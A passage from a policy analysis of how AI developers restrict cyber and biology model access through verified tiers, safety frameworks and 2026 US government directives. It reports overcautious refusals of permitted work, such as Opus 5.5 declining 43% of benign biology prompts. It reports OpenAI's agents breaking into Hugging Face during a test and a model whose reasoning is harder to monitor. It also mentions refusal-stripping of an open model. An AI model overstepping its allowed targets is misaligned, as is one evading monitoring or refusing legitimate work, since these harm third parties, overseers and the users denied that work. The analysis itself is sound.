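TechRadar says in *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* that it could not independently verify these figures. If they are right, removing the classifiers makes almost no difference to such requests, because GPT-5.6 Sol itself still refuses them.

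The 2.0% figure understates what Blue lets users do, because much dangerous work doesn't involve a request of this kind. In *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?*, Fernholz reports that Max Justicz, a startup's technology chief and hobbyist security researcher, used GPT-5.6 Sol through Blue to search code where he had found a flaw years earlier. In two hours, the model found a severe flaw that could have let attackers take over servers running Ubuntu, a widely used operating system. The Debian Project, which maintains the code, fixed the flaw.

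Justicz said he joined Blue by uploading a photo of his driver's licence. His case supports broad access, since a list of important organisations would probably not have included him. It also shows that someone who has passed only a fairly light check can find a serious flaw.

GPT-6 Astra, released in September, was the first model OpenAI placed at its Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI could still offer it widely because not every user got the same abilities. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the broadly released version can do defensive tasks. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra produced about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But its written reasoning was harder to monitor under some adversarial conditions, which is a drawback because OpenAI relies more on monitoring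 as it loosens refusals.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, also rated Critical, on 5 November. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported that only selected Daybreak Red customers could use it at first, and that OpenAI planned to extend access to the whole tier over the following weeks. All Red customers could use GPT-5.6-Cyber from the same day. Approval for Red doesn't automatically include access to GPT-6 Cyber, since OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* lists a further requirement for that model.

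GPT-6 Cyber came with stricter identity and account rules, more monitoring, and more frequent check-ins with OpenAI when a request involves high-risk behaviour, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, which relays reporting by CyberScoop and TechCrunch. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI also trained the model to stay within the targets a researcher sets.

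### Anthropic's path from a small circle to three tiers

Anthropic began with far fewer users. Its *Project Glasswing*, announced on 7 April 2026, gave Claude Mythos Preview to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and did not plan to release the model generally. This was close to what *Asymmetry by Design* calls Deny by Default, while OpenAI's programme was closer to Manage Access.

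In June, Anthropic extended Mythos access to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Expands Mythos Access to 150 More Organizations* reported that they included power, water and healthcare companies and many software suppliers, and that Anthropic estimated a major breach at most of them could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had also received access. But The Decoder's *Anthropic scales Project Glasswing to 150 partners across 15 countries* reported that ENISA's terms were apparently still under negotiation.

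Anthropic then moved to the paired Fable and Mythos models, which reached version 5.2 in November. The two share weights, at least in version 5.1, so someone who gets past Fable's filters could have much the same abilities as a Mythos user. OpenAI trains its cyber models separately. It says that GPT-6 Cyber outperforms Astra on most cyber tasks even when Astra doesn't refuse, so an attacker who defeated Astra's safeguards would still lack some of the restricted model's skill.

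On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing with its scheme for security professionals and created three tiers. The table follows Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, as updated by early December.

| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Limit on users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether flaws are real | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
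| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, but reviews are taking longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations | 25 | None |

Existing Glasswing members move to Specialized Access. All three tiers include Mythos models, and all prohibit extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data.

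Anthropic requires more proof for higher tiers. An individual needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A company applying for Red Team Access must attest that it does background checks, controls its staff's devices and restricts outgoing network traffic. A testing firm also needs evidence such as a recognised accreditation. A small firm without accreditation can instead show a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers, public information about its services, and a recent report, contract or client reference.

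Like OpenAI, Anthropic wants to see what users do, so it requires them to let it retain their data. Organisations with an exemption can use the programme internally without retention. Approval covers work on an organisation's own systems, and a security firm needs separate permission to serve clients. Approval in cybersecurity leaves the biology safeguards unchanged, so the programme varies access by domain as well as by user.

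An independent researcher can now apply for the lowest access tier at either OpenAI or Anthropic, and both companies reserve their most permissive access for organisations or users they have vetted more closely. This dates the comparison from April, when Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* contrasted OpenAI's plan to give thousands of users access with Anthropic's access for about 40 organisations.

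### Sorting biology requests by who should get an answer

OpenAI has a separate biology model, GPT-Rosalind, with a biodefence programme. Any programme of this kind has to decide which questions only verified researchers should be able to ask. SecureBio's BioTIER test offers one way to draw that line. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) explains that specialists with doctorates wrote its 542 prompts and sorted them into three tiers:

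- Catastrophe Avoidance covers a narrow set of the most dangerous topics, which SecureBio thinks developers should restrict.
- Biomedical Dual-Use Research of Concern covers risky topics that verified researchers should be able to ask about.
- Related Biology covers harmless topics and some close to the boundary, which should be open to everyone.

For the general public, a model should refuse every question in the first two tiers and answer every question in the last. SecureBio reports separate scores for refusing and answering, because a model that refused every question would get a perfect score for refusing but be useless to biologists.

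| Model | Date in 2026 | Risky requests refused | Related Biology requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 29 October | About 99% | 37.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 November | About 99% | 56.7% |
| Grok 4.7 | Early October | 88.5% | 97–99% |
| Grok 4.7 | Early November | About 80% | 97–99% |

Opus 5.5 became more useful within a week with almost no loss of caution, so its earlier setting had blocked many requests while preventing little that SecureBio considered dangerous. Even in November it failed to answer 43% of the requests that SecureBio thinks everyone should be able to make. The test deliberately includes some requests close to the boundary, so this figure isn't its refusal rate for ordinary biology questions.

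Grok 4.7 refuses almost no harmless requests, but the share of risky requests it answers rose from 11.5% to about 20%. It is hard to tell whether this is an improvement without estimating how much harm the extra answers could do.

Both changes came from blocks applied outside the model, so the developers probably adjusted their classifiers without retraining. The refusal rate of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on risky requests had earlier risen from 46% to 74%, apparently for the same reason. Developers can quickly correct mistakes or weaken a safeguard this way, so the refusal rate in a launch document may be out of date a month later.

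BioTIER's published scores are a poor measure of how well a developer serves verified researchers, because the refusal score combines the most dangerous topics with those that researchers should be able to discuss. A developer could test this by running the same prompts on an ordinary account and a verified one. If its system worked as SecureBio recommends, the verified account would get answers to prompts in the middle tier but still be refused on those in the most dangerous tier.

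### What the cyber programmes have achieved

Both companies report large numbers of flaws. Anthropic says that the first 50 or so Glasswing partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in about two months. Mythos Preview had already found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and another in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. The maintainers have fixed both.

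OpenAI says its researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 new Firefox flaws that Mozilla rated as high severity. The model also helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers. Of those flaws, 588 were previously unknown. The Vanguard USA puts the cost of the Linux search at $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per exploit.

These results are better evidence about the models than about verified access. OpenAI's own staff found the Firefox and Linux flaws, and OpenAI could have done this without giving any outsider the model. Glasswing's 10,000 flaws and Justicz's Ubuntu flaw are more relevant to verified access because people outside the companies found them.

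There are fewer figures for repairs. OpenAI said in April that Codex Security, its code-scanning product, had helped fix more than 3,000 critical and high-severity flaws. Reports disagree on how many of the more recently discovered flaws have been fixed. The Vanguard USA, citing CyberScoop, reported that the software's owners had patched all the flaws OpenAI previewed with GPT-6 Cyber, but CNA reported only that Mozilla had begun releasing fixes and that OpenAI had sent Linux's maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed patches.

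Finding and reporting a flaw can increase the danger for a while if the flaw isn't fixed quickly, because more people know about it. Todd found in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that experts still described repair as the bottleneck in October.

Approved users still face refusals. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI built for vetted users, completed only 57.3% of advanced requests, and security researchers complained. Anthropic warns that its safeguards may block permitted work in every tier. Justicz thinks OpenAI recently "nerfed" Blue, making it worse at finding flaws. Some researchers told TechCrunch that such limits handicap them against attackers who use open models with the safeguards removed. CBS News reported that Hugging Face had the same problem when it investigated the break-in.

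### What the companies don't publish

Fernholz reports that "thousands" of security professionals take part in Daybreak. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published how many people applied, how many it rejected, how many approved accounts it later banned, or, most importantly, how often it approves someone it should have rejected.

The number of people admitted doesn't help answer that last question. Suppose 10,000 people apply, including 100 criminals, and the check admits 95% of the genuine defenders. If it also admits 5% of the criminals, the programme has 9,410 members, including five criminals. If it admits half of them, the programme has 9,455 members, including 50 criminals. The second programme admits ten times as many criminals, but both could report about 9,400 verified defenders.

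Without the acceptance rate, nobody can tell whether these programmes keep attackers' exposure below the 1.47% that the earlier cyber calculation allowed. The developers may not know the rate either, because a criminal they fail to detect looks like a genuine customer. They could estimate it by hiring people to submit false applications, and then publish the estimate.

The rate of false acceptances should also differ between tiers. Accreditation and a background check are harder to fake than a photo ID, so Red Team Access probably keeps out criminals better than Defense Access does. But a false acceptance into Red Team Access would do more damage, and a state could still get in by setting up a real testing firm and waiting a year.

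### Broad verified access or a small circle

OpenAI argues that no company should decide centrally who gets to defend themselves. Fouad Matin, a researcher there, told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity. Attackers already use AI, and small hospitals and volunteer programmers need protection as much as Microsoft does. A developer that can check identities automatically and monitor use can give thousands of people access without judging each one's importance.

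Joshua Saxe (2026) goes further in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, arguing that developers should make frontier cyber abilities widely available in closed models, with monitoring and a quick response to abuse. He reasons that defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power, and can check software before they release it. He also thinks attackers are unlikely to rely heavily on closed models, because dedicated teams watch for misuse and block it, and open models are only a few months behind.

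His last point is plausible for careful attackers, but many attackers are careless. OpenAI said in November that it was seeing more attempts to misuse AI, including by malicious cyber actors, and Anthropic has banned people for misusing Claude in biology. Monitoring also works only if the company acts before an attack succeeds, and there is little time to act when a model can find a severe flaw in two hours.

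The case for limiting access to a small group is that a few organisations maintain software that almost everyone uses. If they fix it before attackers get the same abilities, millions of others benefit without having access themselves. A developer can also check 50 organisations much more thoroughly than 5,000 individuals. In June Anthropic said that, to its knowledge, no developer yet had safeguards good enough to release a model like Mythos Preview safely to everyone. It expected rivals to match the model within six to 12 months.

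Limiting a capability to a small group of users works less well if they keep what they learn to themselves. Glasswing's first agreements included confidentiality terms, which Anthropic says the partners had asked for. ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* reports that Anthropic relaxed the terms about a month later so partners could warn other companies, governments and the public.

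A developer can combine the two approaches, as Anthropic did, by giving access first to the most important defenders and then to others once the worst flaws are fixed. This seems better than either approach alone when the model is well ahead of its rivals, but it makes less sense when attackers have already downloaded a model that is nearly as capable.

### Whether access makes defenders stronger

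In *Beyond Glasswing*, published by the law and national security site Lawfare, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) think both companies' programmes leave out the hardest part. They helped develop the idea of differential access, so they are not opposed to restrictions. They argue that managed access gives people time, as a lockdown does in a pandemic, but that the time is wasted unless someone uses it to strengthen defenders.

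A hospital that receives access to Mythos still needs staff who understand its findings, a way to test each patch, and permission to interrupt the machines being patched. Many hospitals, ports and water utilities have none of these available. Security companies also have little reason to build products for such a small and varied group of customers.

Ee and Kraprayoon propose a government-backed effort in three parts. First, officials would decide which defenders need help most, because their failure would do the most damage or because, like cloud providers, they protect many others. Developers, security companies and national laboratories would then turn the models into tools that suit those defenders. Finally, engineers would install the tools. The US health research agency ARPA-H already does something similar by spending more than $40 million on tools that find and patch security flaws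 in hospital systems.

The companies have since taken some steps in this direction. OpenAI's *Daybreak* advertises $1 billion in credits for defenders, and OpenAI has partnered with Dragos, which specialises in securing industrial equipment. Anthropic lets approved security firms use Claude on behalf of customers who don't use the model themselves, which could help a utility with no experts of its own. But credits pay for using a model, not for the staff to act on its findings. The number of systems repaired would be a better measure of these programmes than the number of users or credits.

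Restrictions also have drawbacks. Ee and Kraprayoon point out that they delay useful products, divide organisations into those with and without the best AI, and make a developer's claims harder to check. For example, outsiders could not easily test whether Mythos Preview was as dangerous as Anthropic said.

### Companies as judges of who can be trusted

OpenAI promised in April to use clear, objective criteria such as identity checks. The criteria now listed on its help pages are broader and cover an individual's identity, risk, intended use and ability to strengthen the wider security community. The last criterion could help select useful defenders, but two reviewers could easily disagree about whether someone meets it. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

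Anthropic also has a conflict of interest, because it sells Claude Security and decides which other companies may build security products on its least restricted models. The Decoder observes that Anthropic is in effect selling protection against the threat that Glasswing publicises. This doesn't show that Anthropic has treated a competitor unfairly, but a rejected company would have reason to wonder. Anthropic's rules mention no outside appeal, only that applicants can apply again after seven days.

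Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government. The government knows more than Anthropic about foreign intelligence services and doesn't sell AI, but its involvement also gives one country a say over who can use these models to test power grids and banks in other countries. Ee and Kraprayoon already considered the first Glasswing group too heavily weighted towards large American firms.

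Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body bringing together companies and governments might eventually be best placed to do this work. Such a body could set common standards, hear appeals and publish acceptance rates for every developer. But it would probably be slower, and a two-day decision helps a defender with an urgent problem.

### How long the limits last

Restricting a model to verified users helps only while attackers lack a comparable one. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3, whose weights Z.AI published in August. On ExploitBench, which tests whether models can exploit flaws in part of the Chrome browser, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On this task, the head start that Glasswing gave defenders lasted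 about four months.

In another test, a smaller version of GLM-5.3 combined two known flaws into a working attack. This took eight hours of computing and 20 minutes of a person's attention, and cost $20.40. Anthropic's researchers also weakened the model's refusals while keeping most of its abilities. Anthropic has an interest in these findings because it competes with Z.AI and sells restricted access, but they are roughly consistent with AISI's estimate of the gap.

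The gap might grow again. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, report that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber abilities of their latest models, and that Alibaba released its newest Qwen model without the weights. China's government has proposed banning exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure. If other developers follow, defenders could have longer to prepare for the next generation of models, though they would still have to deal with the open models attackers already have. CrowdStrike, a security company, said in October that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries.

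## What developers' policies and governments require before release

OpenAI and Anthropic now restrict their strongest cyber models in similar ways, but only OpenAI's written safety policy sets levels of cyber ability that require stronger safeguards. This matters because a company can widen an access programme whenever it likes unless a law or its own rules prevent it.

### Which domains have a threshold

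Most large developers have promised to set capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which a policy requires stronger safeguards. In the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024, they agreed to define the points at which severe risks would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated". METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve published policies. Nine contain capability thresholds and nine have conditions for halting a release, according to METR's figures as cited in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*.

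OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last revised in April 2025, tracks biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European law, also covers loss of control and harmful manipulation. The newer framework sorts cyber abilities into three tiers, and the upper two closely match the High and Critical levels of the *Preparedness Framework*. A Tier 2 model could automate whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets". A Tier 3 model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a goal.

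Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has four thresholds. A model crosses the first if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known chemical or biological weapons. It crosses the second if it can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new ones. The third covers systems that people rely on so heavily that sabotage by the AI could make a later catastrophe more likely. The fourth covers automated research, though for now Anthropic tests only for research on AI.

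Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, from September 2025, covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. Meta's 2025 framework covers cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons.

### Ability or harm

OpenAI defines its thresholds by what a model can do. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold depends on whether the model gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* points out that a model could therefore reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold. Meta also starts from outcomes, asking whether a model would enable a particular catastrophe. Anthropic's biological thresholds describe the help a model can give, but cover only weapons that could cause catastrophic damage.

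Whether a model crosses an ability threshold doesn't depend on whether it stays on the developer's servers or anyone can download it, so the policy needs another rule linking ability to the form of release. A harm threshold, read literally, already depends on who gets the model. In the earlier cyber estimate, for example, the estimated harm from one model was far lower under verified access than under a public API. A company with a harm threshold could argue that the restricted version never crossed it, but that argument would rest on numbers nobody has measured.

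Ability is easier to test, but developers still have trouble saying whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic (2026) decided in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for AI research, while admitting that ruling this out took judgements "more subjective than we would like". OpenAI sometimes treats a model as over a threshold when it can't show that the model is under it. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before, after a few days of internal tests.

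### What a model above the threshold needs

OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before it releases a model rated High, and also during development for one rated Critical. It says it chooses safeguards with the model's "release and distribution strategy" in mind and won't deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. It doesn't list which forms of release are permitted for each tier, so it could release GPT-6 Astra widely even though the model was rated Critical.

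This flexibility makes the policy hard to enforce. The April 2025 critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that the sections on safeguards didn't specify how sure OpenAI had to be that the safeguards worked, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The complaint seems fair, since two people who agree that a model is High could still disagree about whether a public API is safe enough, and the framework wouldn't settle it.

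OpenAI thinks monitoring a model after release may work better against harmful manipulation than testing it beforehand. It can monitor a model it hosts, but would lose most of this protection if it published the weights.

Since October 2024, Anthropic's requirements have depended on who can use a system. At first, systems open to everyone had to pass intensive red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat the safeguards. For internal use and sufficiently trusted users, a combination of access controls and monitoring was enough. The current policy keeps classifiers for general users and allows exemptions for trusted ones.

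Anthropic's policy has no separate rule for open weights, but it more or less implies one. Anthropic thinks any developer whose model crosses the first biological threshold should be able to argue that neither using its products nor stealing the weights would make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. If theft of the weights would be too dangerous, publishing them would be even more so. This is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following all such recommendations on its own, though it expects to meet this one.

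Under the first version of its policy, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The February 2026 rewrite narrowed that promise and separated what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks every developer should do. Anthropic's reason was that if careful companies stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace. It still promises to delay in certain circumstances, for example if it has a model that can automate AI research and no competitor is close behind.

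Meta's 2025 framework links release to risk most directly. Meta would release a moderate-risk model, keep a high-risk one within a small research team until it had reduced the risk, and stop developing a critical-risk one. The weakness is the definition discussed earlier, which counts a model as critical only if the catastrophe would not happen without it. Google DeepMind requires a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, before making a model generally available.

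### Who decides

All four companies make the decision themselves. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, approve the company's periodic risk reports and any release plans that depend on them. If their approval relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are just as risky, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, must also approve the report. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations to the company's leaders.

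| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version | Preparedness Framework, April 2025; Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4, July 2026 | Frontier Safety Framework 3.0, September 2025 | Frontier AI Framework, 2025 |
| Cyber threshold | Yes, at two levels | None in this policy | Yes, at one level | Yes |
| Biological threshold | Yes | Yes, at two levels | Yes | Yes |
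| Ability or harm | Ability | Mostly ability, with a minimum scale of damage for weapons | Added expected harm | Outcome |
| What crossing requires | Safeguards suited to the form of release | Filters for general users, exemptions for trusted ones, protection of weights | A safety case before general release | No release at high risk; no further development at critical risk |
| Who decides | Company leaders, advised by an internal group | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; sometimes the board and trust | An internal governance body | A leadership team |

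Outsiders can comment on a release but cannot veto it. Anthropic must get an external review when a risk report covers a model that crosses the company's threshold for AI research and the report's public version leaves out important information. Its trust can also request a review. The reviewers have 30 days to publish their comments, but Anthropic may decide before they finish. A model's great skill at hacking would not trigger a mandatory review on its own. Anthropic writes that third parties would ideally judge whether developers' safety arguments are good enough.

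### Anthropic's missing cyber threshold

The cybersecurity gap in Anthropic's policy is long-standing and may be deliberate. Version 2.2, from May 2025, mentioned sophisticated cyberattacks as a possible danger but left the threshold and safeguards undecided. Version 3.0 dropped the category, and none of the four revisions since then restored it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists recent policy changes on AI research, new weapons and reporting, but none on cybersecurity.

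Anthropic has a tiered system for evaluating models against cyber and other risks. It describes the system in its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published in December 2025 to satisfy Californian law. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that cyberattacks were among the risks covered.

Anthropic calls the Responsible Scaling Policy its account of best practice, even where that goes beyond the law. Oddly, cybersecurity appears as a category of risk only in the document Anthropic wrote to comply with the law. One possible explanation is that the voluntary policy uses "catastrophic" for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. A cyberattack that costs $1 billion is a catastrophe under Californian law but might not be one under this definition.

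Anthropic also enforces cyber restrictions in its products, although its main policy sets no cyber threshold. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 on ten simulated multistage cyber operations, with five attempts at each, under the safeguards that different customers would face.

| Access | Attempts the safeguards blocked at some point | Attempts that succeeded |
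|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customers | 50 of 50, all at the first prompt | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46 of 50 | 4 |
| Red Team Access | 0 of 50 | 34 |

On this test, access made a large difference to what the model would do for a user. Anthropic ran the test itself and did not report how well the filters would block users who try to disguise their requests.

### The same cyber range in April 2026

Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 each completed The Last Ones, AISI's test on a simulated company network, in three of ten runs. OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as High under the cyber threshold in its main safety policy, while Anthropic's main safety policy had no cyber threshold.

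Anthropic nevertheless restricted access more tightly. It gave Mythos Preview only to the 50 or so Glasswing organisations, while OpenAI let the public use GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards and loosened them for verified defenders.

Mythos Preview would probably have counted as High under OpenAI's policy. A model qualifies if it automates the discovery and exploitation of important flaws, and Mythos Preview had found serious ones in widely used software. A model also qualifies if it can attack "reasonably hardened" targets, but success on The Last Ones doesn't show this, because it had no active defences. Even with a High rating, OpenAI's policy would have allowed a public release with good enough safeguards. Anthropic thought nobody had such safeguards yet, and this judgement seems to have led the two companies to different decisions more than the presence or absence of a threshold did.

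Anthropic's policy allowed the restriction. On 2 April, five days before announcing Glasswing, the company revised the policy to make clear that it could pause development whenever it thought this appropriate, even if no rule required a pause. It described the revision as a clarification.

Anthropic was cautious without a threshold, but its Responsible Scaling Policy would have let it give everyone the cyber abilities of Mythos Preview, provided it kept the required protections against biological misuse. Its caution therefore doesn't show that thresholds are unnecessary. OpenAI would at least have had to explain why its safeguards were sufficient. How useful this obligation is depends on whether outsiders can check the explanation. Two companies and two models are far too few to show whether thresholds make developers more careful.

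### European and state law

Legislators have mostly built on frameworks that companies had already written. GovAI traces California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act partly to company frameworks such as Anthropic's. None of these laws specifies which models may be released with open weights and which must be offered only through an API.

The EU comes closest to making the form of release part of the assessment. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning risks serious enough to affect society as a whole. Developers can show they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. The Code treats the release and distribution strategy as one of the factors that can create risk, and developers have to choose safeguards that suit it. OpenAI promises to do this in the document that serves as its public summary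 under the Code. Meta declined to sign the Code in 2025.

The Code also lets a developer do a lighter assessment if a new model poses no greater risk than an earlier one whose risks were acceptable. METR (2025) puts this rule under its own heading, "Similarly safe or safer models", in a template for company frameworks that draws mainly on the Code. The rule makes sense for a company that replaces a hosted model with a cheaper version of similar ability.

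The Code considers differences in safeguards and in what users can do with a model, as well as test scores. Comparing test scores alone would not be enough. If a company has offered a model through an API for six months without trouble and then publishes the weights, the model's scores will stay the same, but users will be able to remove its safeguards. An assessment of the hosted version should therefore not cover the open one.

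California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. It also protects employees who raise concerns. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, defines catastrophic risk by the same thresholds as SB 53: 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

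In the framework it wrote to comply with SB 53, OpenAI counts risks from the "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model. This wording covers theft of stored weights as well as a public launch, so a model can be covered even if the company never releases it. However, OpenAI applies the framework to internal use only in some cases, where a model might get around human oversight.

SB 53 leaves developers to decide how good at hacking a model must be before they withhold it from the public, and how well a filter must work. They must publish their decisions and follow them. Anthropic supported the law, and argues that it stops companies from abandoning their commitments "quietly" when models improve or competition increases. It also prefers flexible standards because detailed technical rules might soon be out of date, which is a reasonable argument given how quickly the cyber results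 of 2026 changed. But flexibility also gives companies an incentive to write vague frameworks, because these are easier to comply with than precise ones.

In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, published by the Brennan Center for Justice, an American law and policy institute, Toh (2026) argues that safeguards must also address risky uses of advanced models that happen out of public view. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents supports this view because it happened during an internal test, when a rule that applied only at public release would not yet have taken effect.

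### The American restrictions of June 2026

In June 2026 the US government went much further than any of these laws by deciding who could use particular models. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) describes the main events.

Early in the month, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a framework for the government to examine the most advanced AI models for national security risks for up to 30 days before public release. The order described participation as voluntary.

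Anthropic then unveiled Fable 5, for general use, and Mythos 5, its stronger cyber model. Within days the government issued a directive barring foreign nationals from using either. Anthropic took both models offline for everyone. It probably had little choice, since the operator of a public service doesn't normally know its customers' nationality.

On 26 June OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, only customers approved by the administration could use its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol. There were about 20, and OpenAI did not name them. Hours later Anthropic said the government had allowed Mythos 5 to return for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, but Fable 5 stayed offline.

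Officials had grown more worried about cyberattacks since Anthropic warned in the spring that its Mythos model was unusually good at finding software flaws. David Sacks, who co-leads Trump's council of science and technology advisers, complained that Anthropic's chief executive had come to Washington and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon". Sacks thought the warning had alarmed everyone, though he accepted there was "some truth to it".

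OpenAI complied but objected to the process, which it said should not become "the long-term default". It expected the model to be more widely available within weeks. OpenAI said GPT-5.6 Sol was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out attacks, and did not cross the company's risk threshold. It accepted that the model might pose unforeseen risks, especially when combined with other tools, and cited this as a reason for a phased release.

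Others objected more strongly. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, said the administration was choosing who got access company by company, with "No law. No process. No oversight." Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief, said that almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry saw a factual basis for the action against Fable 5.

The government let Mythos 5 return before Fable 5, although Mythos 5 was the more powerful model. Mythos 5 was going to a small, approved group, while Fable 5 was going to the whole public and relied on filters to prevent misuse. The earlier cyber estimate also rated verified access as far more protective than filters. An official who distrusted the filters could sensibly have approved Mythos 5 and waited on Fable 5. But if the filters worked as well as Anthropic believed, the delay deprived ordinary users of a useful model and prevented very little harm.

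The original directive is harder to defend because nationality is a poor guide to what someone will do with a model. Restricting access by nationality excludes a British hospital's security team but admits an American criminal. The restriction makes more sense against foreign governments, but they are also the attackers best able to find an American to open an account for them.

The government's actions also weakened its own order. A developer that had volunteered for a 30-day review could have planned around it. Instead, Anthropic lost two models after launch under a mandatory directive, while the government was still working out how the voluntary review would operate. The review framework was still unfinished when Mythos 5 returned.

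The restrictions did not last long. Ordinary customers could use GPT-5.6 Sol by August, and SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that Anthropic had made Fable 5 available worldwide again and published more detail about its cyber safeguards. Anthropic sorts requests into prohibited use, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use, and then blocks, monitors or allows them. It also drafted a scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks, the methods people use to get around a model's restrictions. Companies and governments could use the scale to discuss whether a weakness justifies taking a model offline.

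The government still helps decide who gets the least restricted models, through joint reviews of applicants for Anthropic's Specialized Access tier. Its role is much narrower than in June because it doesn't cover the ordinary public version. The government also reviews the users, whereas the executive order provided for a review of the model.

### Google's Gemini 4 Argon

On 30 September, Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026), an AFP report, said that Google would withhold its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for now and give access only to a limited group.

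By then OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had each withheld at least one leading model, or its most dangerous abilities, from the general public. Their policies gave little reason to expect such similar decisions, since one defines its cyber threshold by ability, one by expected harm, and one has no cyber threshold. The companies may have acted alike because they faced similar evidence, or because none wanted its model to cause the first disaster. Neither reason would oblige them to keep restricting access if a competitor released a comparable model to everyone.
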